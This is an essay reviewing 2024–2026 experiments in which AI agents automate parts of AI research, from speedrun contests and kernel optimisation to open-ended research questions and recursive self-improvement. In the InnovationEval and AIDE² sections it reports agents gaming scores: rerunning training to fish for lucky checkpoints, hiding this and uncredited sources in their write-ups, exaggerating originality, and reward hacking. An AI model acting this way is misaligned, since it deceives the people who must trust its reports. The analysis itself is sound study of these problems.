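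The only human comparison was Karpathy's own earlier tuning of the code. He said the improvements were real and added up, and that he had missed them when working by hand, but he did not yet consider them groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments, such as new constants for the rule that updates the model. One was a change of random seed, which sets only the starting numbers, so any gain from it was luck. If chance made even 1% of useless changes look good, a search of 700 trials would produce about seven false improvements.

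### RE-Bench and the eight-hour crossover

The best-known early comparison of AI agents with people was *RE-Bench*, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released in 2024. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, each scored automatically. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat Wijk and colleagues' strong reference solutions.

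The agents had the same total time as the experts, but could divide it among several attempts and count only the best. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight. The agents made quick gains and then had little left to find, as the apple-picking model predicts, while the experts made better use of extra time.

That result describes the models of 2024. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded set of time-horizon tasks was nearly saturated. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. The time horizon has since reached about a work week, five times the eight hours that the RE-Bench experts had. People may still overtake agents on longer projects, but eight hours is no longer a good estimate of when.

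### How much room people had left for improvement

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

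Because the test stays the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models became much better at this work. The comparison with people is weaker because it stops at a fourfold speedup, so it doesn't show how far a good engineer would get in a month. The program also has a lot of room for improvement if one person can make it four times as fast in a working day. The test is small, too. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes it as optimising a model on a CPU node, which uses ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that large training runs use.

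Slack can produce much larger gains than this. In AlgoTune, another test of speeding up code, one of the largest speedups was a factor of 142. Cunningham and Shetty explain that the agent replaced plain Python with calls to a standard mathematical library, which any experienced programmer would know to try.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve code that already mattered to the company. AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search, in which Gemini models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and the better programs become the starting point for more changes. Gemini's training uses kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy calculation on a chip, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve made an important one 23% faster. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

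At Google's scale, 0.7% is worth a great deal of money, but neither result is a large acceleration. If the kernel took up a tenth of training time, making it 23% faster would shorten training by about 2%. In both cases, people supplied the problem and the automatic tests, and the baseline was what Google's engineers had already deployed.

Agents can also beat people at tasks on which experts have competed directly. In January 2026, the system TTT-Discover improved by more than 15% on the best human version of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The engineers who had set the task said that its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". Crystallized skill can produce this kind of improvement if it is applied persistently enough.

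Agents therefore improve neglected code by large multiples, and code that experts have already tuned by a few per cent to a few tens of per cent. An AI company has both kinds, since its main training code has had years of attention and many of its internal tools have had very little. A 52-fold gain on a small test program is no reason to expect a similar gain in the company's research as a whole.

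### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more detailed comparison of people and agents, because both have worked on the same code in public. It is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records.

Some of the human contributions were deep, such as the Muon optimizer, which came out of original research for the contest in October 2024. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of training text. Muon reshapes each adjustment so that it changes the model about equally in many directions instead of mostly in a few. It cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and companies have since used it to train models thousands of times larger, including Kimi K2.

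The agents' patches were much shallower. One saved about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. Another saved about 0.9% by merging two operations so the chip no longer had to write an intermediate result to memory.

However, this doesn't show that people have deep ideas and agents don't. Many human records relied on shallow ideas too, and two of the largest, with gains of about 30% each, came from importing techniques others had developed. Agents also joined late, after people had already made those gains. Only four of the 77 records credit AI systems, which is too few for a fair comparison with the best human idea in two years.

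Deliberate experiments are more informative and show rapid change. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known records, even with detailed hints.

About a year later, agents set a record on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change the optimizer and a few related settings but not the model or its data. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes running two agents on this version for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of GPU time. Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the count to 2,930 steps, 2% below the best human entry of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950.

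The agents had considerable human help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or fixated on one method. Claude repeatedly reported that it had run out of options and stopped to wait for instructions. The agents could also read what human contestants published, and several ideas in their final entries came from that work. When the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

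#### The same contest without the internet

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access, using 18 models in 153 runs. Each run had eight GPUs and could last more than a week. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and knew that a better method existed. The latest claimed human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record |
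|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 this time. Its best new run lasted about a day, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the May result depended heavily on human ideas. Claude Fable 5 beat the May record by a wide margin even though it couldn't look anything up. It finished 194 steps ahead of the next model, which is too large a lead to be chance, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours.

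None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the models found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad result, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code, and removed parts that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt the score separately but improved it together.

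Improving a fixed score therefore still requires some research judgement, because someone has to decide which noisy results to believe. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate. In 42, it also discovered that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, which the agents had not been told, and several agents redesigned their tests to take advantage of this.

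Checking a measurement's noise before relying on it is standard laboratory advice, and a model could have learned it from thousands of sources. So although the agents adapted to something they hadn't been told, they didn't necessarily need fluid intelligence to do it. Training seems able to supply careful experimental habits.

Prime Intellect isn't sure whether the lack of new methods reflects a real limit or the way the contest works. The contest is probably part of the reason. A new optimizer usually does worse than a well-tuned old one until someone tunes its settings, so agents that keep only what improves the score will tend to discard it. In May, for example, the agents tried an optimizer called SOAP without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and gave up on it. Both agents' best entries later included a version of SOAP.

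Agents also do much worse with less time. Prime Intellect cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with about 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

### The automated weak-to-strong experiment

Speedrun agents know roughly what an improvement will look like. Anthropic gave its agents a less familiar problem, which is how a weak AI model can train a stronger one when the weak model makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe it as an open research problem, but it has a fixed score:

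performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after the weak model, the teacher, has taught it. The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half of the gap between them.

Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder, each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts. Anthropic says the agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

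The agents worked for a total of about 800 hours. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many, so the experiment compares budgets more than abilities. The result is just as useful to a company, because 800 hours of an expert's time would cost far more than $18,000 and take much longer.

The methods did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products. One possible explanation is that the experiment used small models, with about four billion parameters in the strong one and half a billion in the weak one, and techniques often fail to scale up. Another is that repeated scoring on one server favours methods that suit that test. In either case, the agents improved the score but did much less to achieve its underlying purpose.

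This experiment left more decisions to the agents than any other fixed-score experiment on AI systems. The agents formed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, and some forms of open-ended research require little more than that. But people chose the problem, decided what counted as a solution, and were the only ones to test the answer in the setting that mattered.

### Proofs as discoveries that a computer can check

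In mathematics, a good score can be the whole goal. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is correct, so it will not fail a later test at a larger scale. The proofs of autumn 2026 are therefore the clearest evidence of what agents can discover when the check is perfect.

The most famous example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of agent time if all of them worked throughout.

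A large search was clearly part of this, but the agents must also have had a good sense of which routes were worth following. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step has ten plausible continuations, there are 10^50 possible routes, and 10,000 agents could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

That sense could have come from stored skill, since mathematicians have written a great deal about these equations, or from reasoning that went beyond the literature. The agents couldn't have simply looked up the answer, because experts had failed to solve the problem for decades. They most likely used both stored skill and new reasoning, but a finished proof doesn't show how much of each. It also doesn't test fluid intelligence in the strict sense, because the agents had so much prior knowledge to draw on.

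The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from people, the agents' achievement, though enormous, was in execution. If the agents found the idea themselves, the result is much stronger evidence that they can supply the part of a proof that existing methods don't cover.

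According to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force.

Agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics before anyone had built a system that learns as efficiently as a person. Other research that ends in a proof or a similarly reliable check may not need such a system either. Most AI research doesn't end in such a check. A faster kernel comes close, because a computer can confirm both its speed and its output. A better way to train or supervise large models is much harder to check, since the only conclusive test may be to train one.

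### What people decided before the agents started

| Experiment | What people supplied | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and the automatic tests | How to rewrite the program |
| Autoresearch | The training code, the score and a five-minute limit | Which of many small changes to try |
| Speedrun, August 2026 | The rules, the baseline, and the choice of which runs to continue after a day | Which methods to combine, how to test them and which results to believe |
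| Anthropic's training-code test | The program and the correctness checks | How to make it faster |
| Weak-to-strong | The problem, the score and a vague starting direction | Hypotheses, methods and experiments |
| Navier–Stokes proof | The question, and possibly some of the method | The rest of the proof |

The evidence that agents can handle execution is strong. It comes from several companies working on different problems, and results have improved steeply wherever the same test has been run more than once. Companies choose which experiments to publish, so the average attempt has probably gone less well than these. This concern doesn't apply to Anthropic's test, which the company repeats with every release, or to the August speedrun, which includes results from weak models as well as strong ones.

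These experiments provide no evidence about whether agents can choose the goal, because people chose it in every case. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents cannot develop a set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by improving a score step by step. An agent also cannot tell from a rising score that its whole approach has failed and that it should start again. The researchers therefore gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the answers.

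How much this matters depends on how much AI research already comes with a score. Making models cheaper to train and run has one, as does raising their results on a given benchmark, but deciding which benchmark is worth improving on does not. If a few people can set good targets for thousands of agents, fixed-score work could speed up research a great deal without any agent choosing a goal. But setting those targets is a human-only task, and the weak-to-strong experiment shows how easily even a sensible target can fail to serve its purpose.

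### Whether any improvement made the next one easier

Agents that improve a score have made some product better, such as a kernel or a training program. For acceleration to sustain itself, they would have to improve the system that does the improving. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a "recursive gain" occurs when a system helps build a successor that needs less work to achieve an improvement of similar size, or that achieves a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

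AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and sped up part of Gemini's training, so in a loose sense it contributed to its own development. But slightly faster training does not by itself make a model better at inventing kernels. Google could use the savings to build a better model, in which case people would be deciding how to turn one improvement into the next.

Anthropic's training-code test comes closer to measuring the right thing. Later models improved the same starting program more than earlier ones did, but the test can't show why the later models are better. Claude wrote a growing share of Anthropic's code over that year, but the company also had more computing power and its researchers had new ideas.

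The most direct attempt to improve the improver is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe it as two loops, one inside the other:

1. A research agent works on a set of AI R&D tasks, with a fixed budget for each. It can see one score for its attempts, while a second score, on hidden data, gives its grade.
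2. Another agent, in the outer loop, reads the code and grades of the research agents so far and rewrites the best one.
3. The new version attempts the same tasks on the same budget.
4. If its grade is higher, it becomes the version for the next rewrite.

The research agent's language model never changes. The outer agent can rewrite only the scaffold, which controls how the research agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its work. People supplied both language models, the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

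In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the run. Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade did not penalise it.

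Most of the changes were sound, familiar engineering. The first agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies, using a 2002 method for playing slot machines with unknown payouts. The final agent also read a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. A rule for avoiding lucky high scores also passed, but it never changed the agent's choice.

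These results show that agents can build a better research agent than the one they started with, but they don't show a recursive gain, because the outer agent never changed. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had spent two years developing. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up, as expected with a fixed outer agent.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the best research agent from the first 50 steps in the outer loop, where it had to improve a copy of itself. For comparison, the production agent tried to improve the same copy. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps. The new agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the production agent's at 0.782. The new agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, which would be a recursive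 gain if the difference were real. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied a lot, and they say that more runs would be too expensive.

The original run's final grade was 0.778, so three quite different efforts finished within 0.004 of one another. This could be a coincidence, or it could mean that a scaffold can get only so much out of a fixed language model. In that case, even a much better improver would soon have had nothing left to improve. A fuller loop would have to retrain the model as well, and each round would then take far more time and computing power.

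Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of systems that improve themselves, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. They argue that supporting this claim requires a "swap test", in which the earlier and later improvers start from the same system with the same budget and an independent test compares what they produce. Only four of the 26 studies had compared improvers with the same starting system and budget. Among the 90 studies that described their own work as recursive self-improvement, only 22% had tested the results of repeating the whole loop at least twice, so many of the reported gains could be partly due to one lucky run.

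The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that some systems have become better at producing their own updates in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement. Few researchers have run the right comparison, so we can infer little from the missing evidence about whether such acceleration is possible. But large gains on fixed scores, including Anthropic's factor of 52, can't yet count as evidence that an acceleration would sustain itself.

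## Experiments in which agents take on an open research question

Fixed-score experiments leave out work such as choosing hypotheses and abandoning a failed approach. This work looks more like novel problem solving than anything else in AI R&D, so giving it to agents is the closest available test of whether stored skill is enough. It also resembles how many people expect automation to happen. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume researchers will delegate entire projects to agents and then judge the results.

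Grading is the hard part, because no program can check whether an answer to an open question is good. Experimenters have relied on anonymous peer reviewers, on researchers who had already spent months on the same question, or on comparisons with human results that the agents had not seen.

### AI-written papers under peer review

In the first experiments, developers submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, comes up with ideas, searches through possible experiments and writes up the results. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. That year Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped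 prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Acceptance at the workshop is weak evidence of research ability. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions (Clune 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*). Generating a paper also costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Even if a workshop accepted weak papers only 30% of the time, a developer who submitted three would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one accepted.

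The main conferences are stricter, but their decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that repeating the review process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Many reviewers also know little about a paper's exact topic, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to check every line.

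### The shadow evaluations

To get better-informed judges, Kirgis and his colleagues had researchers each grade an agent's answer to the central question of their own unpublished paper, as they would grade a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers are unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call Personas, examined whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. When new data drift away from the examples such a model was given, it can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when accuracy fell but not when the drift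 was harmless, without seeing the correct answers for the new data.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be sufficient. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

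Both papers failed clearly:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected most to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

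The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

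Both reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Training a model narrowly on harmful advice can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, and the Personas agent found that training it only on the style of such advice did not have this effect. Africa found this small discovery interesting. The agents were therefore competent at the start of the project and at the routine work throughout, but they failed when they met problems with their first ideas.

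### Five ways in which the agents failed

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five recurring failures.

The Personas agent showed poor judgement about what publishable research requires. It set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, but when the first gave some basic positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It then picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words.

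*Uncreative responses to criticism.* Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The reviews listed the worst faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, a tool from Stanford. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting this tool on its own.

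*Failure to abandon a dead end.* The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that it had failed.

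*Poor use of resources.* According to R&D World, the two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

*Forgetting instructions.* Both agents knew that their papers could have at most nine pages of content, but both papers ran onto a tenth. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for that alone. One agent also never used the paid review it was instructed to get.

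Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent rejected in the third example don't work. The agent was therefore right to drop them, even though it had tested them badly. Its mistakes were to generalise from them and to stop looking.

### The repeat with a second model and scaffold

A poor scaffold can make a good model look incapable, so the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold obtained a new review of the paper and restarted it.

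Most of the failures recurred. The agent's experiments were too small, its paper contributed nothing new, and some figures were badly formatted. Its one improvement was finding real data that had drifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper. It ran out of money with nearly 100 hours, most of its time, remaining. The scaffold's restarts had prevented the early stopping that left most of the other agent's money unspent, but they had not enabled the agent to plan a project.

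### InnovationEval

In a second experiment, InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked agents to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Early results were published in October 2026 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

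Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods it had access to. But its technique also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time and counted only the gains from the technique itself, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

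The task had a score, so the lack of an automatic check can't explain this result. Unlike most fixed-score experiments, this one required a new technique, a requirement that Prime Intellect's agents had also failed to meet in the speedrun.

The comparison is harsh, though, because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing it had worked, and most new ideas from human researchers don't beat a strong baseline either. No human team started from the same code with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, so the result doesn't show how much worse the agents were than an ordinary researcher.

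Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless technique more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also exaggerated how original their techniques were.

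In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and his colleagues found no significant reward hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Its reporting was misleading in InnovationEval, most likely because that experiment gave it a score to raise. On software tasks with definite scores, METR (2026) also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its own scaffold.

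Misleading reports reduce the value of automated research even when some of the results are good, because a person has to check every result. If checking a result takes a tenth as long as producing it by hand, people can't get results more than ten times as fast, however many agents they run.

### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI could use these models to test whether exposure to the technique in training was enough, but no longer whether they would have invented it.

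GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model in any of these runs matched the original result.

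Applying a published method is one of the clearest examples of crystallized skill in research, so these runs count against the view that agents have all the stored skill they need and lack only originality. They also seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which the engineering succeeded, but running an experiment without errors is easier than getting a new technique to work. When a technique shows no benefit at first, the researcher has to work out whether the cause is a bug, the wrong settings, or a bad idea.

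Fable 5.1's decision to give up is especially informative because SDPO is known to work, whereas in most research nobody can tell whether an abandoned idea would have succeeded. Here the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its negative experiments, as weaker models had from single bad results in the August speedrun.

The shortfall has other possible explanations. The task asked for a new technique, so a model that recognised SDPO had some reason to change it. Research papers often leave out details that matter, and the settings may have taken months to tune. A human engineer with the same paper and budget might also have fallen short. Still, the runs suggest that agents would fail on some research projects even if people supplied all the ideas. More practice at getting difficult methods to work might prevent such failures without making the agents better at handling novelty.

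### What a different scaffold changed

Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) provides the best evidence that the scaffold matters. They gave agents the research questions behind three ICLR oral presentations, without web access. They divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve smaller discoveries and counted how many the agents made.

Their scaffold, Station, is a simulated research community. Six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung added two rules to stop agents from drifting towards easy questions:

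- Each agent has to submit a research proposal to a supervisor, which is another agent, and keep to it for a fixed period. The supervisor allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases.
- At regular intervals, each agent has to pause and reassess its work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field.

Station was compared with two other systems that had the same amount of experiment time. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions running on each of the three models.

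| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing network forms plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Whether language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How networks with a memory represent time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Removing the two added rules lowered Station's score on the first question from 75.8% to 57.9%, so the rules account for only about a quarter of its lead over Codex there. The rest presumably comes from several models exploring independently and building on a shared record.

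The absolute scores may overstate the agents' research ability. The paper behind the first question appeared in 2025, so models from 2026 may have seen it in training. Chung, one of its authors, also helped design both Station and the test. Neither point easily explains why the other systems did so much worse, since they used some of the same models and received the same questions and materials. However, recovering three-quarters of a paper's findings is a lower standard than writing a paper that its authors would accept. For the first two questions, the agents also received the trained networks and other materials they needed, which left them fewer decisions about what to study.

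The agents did best at finding patterns and worst at explaining them. On the first question, they found signs that the network was planning but did not discover that it plans both forwards from the present and backwards from the goal. On the third question, where they had to train the networks themselves, they spent much of their effort on improving the networks' memory, which can be clearly scored, and less on explaining how it worked. Du and Chung call this a streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

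They also asked an author of the first paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. Three-quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question.

Even so, the agents discovered some things that nobody had told them. One task concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on apparently meaningless numbers that another model produced. The agents found that using more training capacity helped the trait pass on up to a point, then surprisingly stopped it. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern in a paper released after the models' training data ended. The agents then found that training only the model's earlier layers let the trait pass on again, which Du and Chung believe is a new result. People had to pick these findings out of the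 agents' output, so the examples don't show how often the agents produced something worthwhile.

### What each failure might reveal

Claude Opus 4.8 failed in the shadow evaluations but contributed to Station's much better results. A failure in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do. The failures probably also have different causes.

A shortage of time or computing power is the least likely explanation. The two Opus agents left more than half of their money unspent, and the experts objected more to their choice of experiments than to the number. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* states in a heading that compute is not the bottleneck. GPT-5.6 Sol did run out of money, but only because it spent so much on early ideas. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, but the agents got only one question from each paper, with a budget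 that the authors had thought sufficient.

The agents' poor sense of time looks like a gap in training. Kirgis and his colleagues suggest that models' estimates of how long work takes come from human writing, and don't reflect that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Similar problems appear in other tasks and in older models. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trying to learn a hidden judge's preferences didn't make full use of their resources by default. *InnovatorBench*, which tested older models such as GPT-5, also found impatience and poor management of resources. Developers could correct this by training models on longer projects.

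The scaffold seems a more likely cause of the forgotten instructions. When the record of a long run no longer fits in a model's working memory, the scaffold replaces it with a summary that leaves out details. The bug in OpenClaw made this worse by forcing the TabPFN agent to restart fourteen times and the Personas agent five times. Kirgis and his colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, since both papers were bad in similar ways. That comparison is weak, because the agent with more restarts got the lower score. The similar failure in Codex, which doesn't use OpenClaw, is better evidence that the restarts didn't matter.

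Judging whether a paper is good enough may require a training signal that is currently missing. The AI reviewers correctly identified many of the faults. If their verdicts are reliable, developers could use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would make this kind of research more like scored tasks. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

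The finding most relevant to fluid intelligence is that the agents could not recover when their plans failed. At the start of a project, an agent can draw on thousands of published papers for hypotheses. After six hypotheses have failed for reasons specific to that project, it has much less to draw on. The agents did well at the start and badly after such failures, as one would expect of systems with much stored skill and little fluid intelligence.

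The coauthors disagree about what caused this failure. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they reasoned badly, or became locked into an early conclusion and couldn't take in evidence against it. Giving the failed project and its reviews to a new agent with no memory of the earlier work could help separate these explanations. If the new agent proposed a much better experiment, the first had probably become locked in, and a scaffold could fix that by starting again more often. If it did no better, a lack of creativity would be more likely. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have started new copies of themselves in this way but rarely did.

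The agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned ambitious ideas too soon and worked on unambitious ones for too long. Station's rule against changing direction addresses the first problem, its regular reassessments address the second, and together they helped. Both are ordinary advice that a supervisor might give a doctoral student, so some of what looks like missing fluid intelligence may be missing research habits, which people can write into a scaffold. But the agents still missed the deeper explanations.

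Agents might eventually write such rules for themselves. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and his colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the basic problems. These were much the same mistakes the research agents had made. AIDE² had more success at improving a research agent, but it could test every rewrite against a score.

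### Small samples, prior beliefs and the limits on Fable 5

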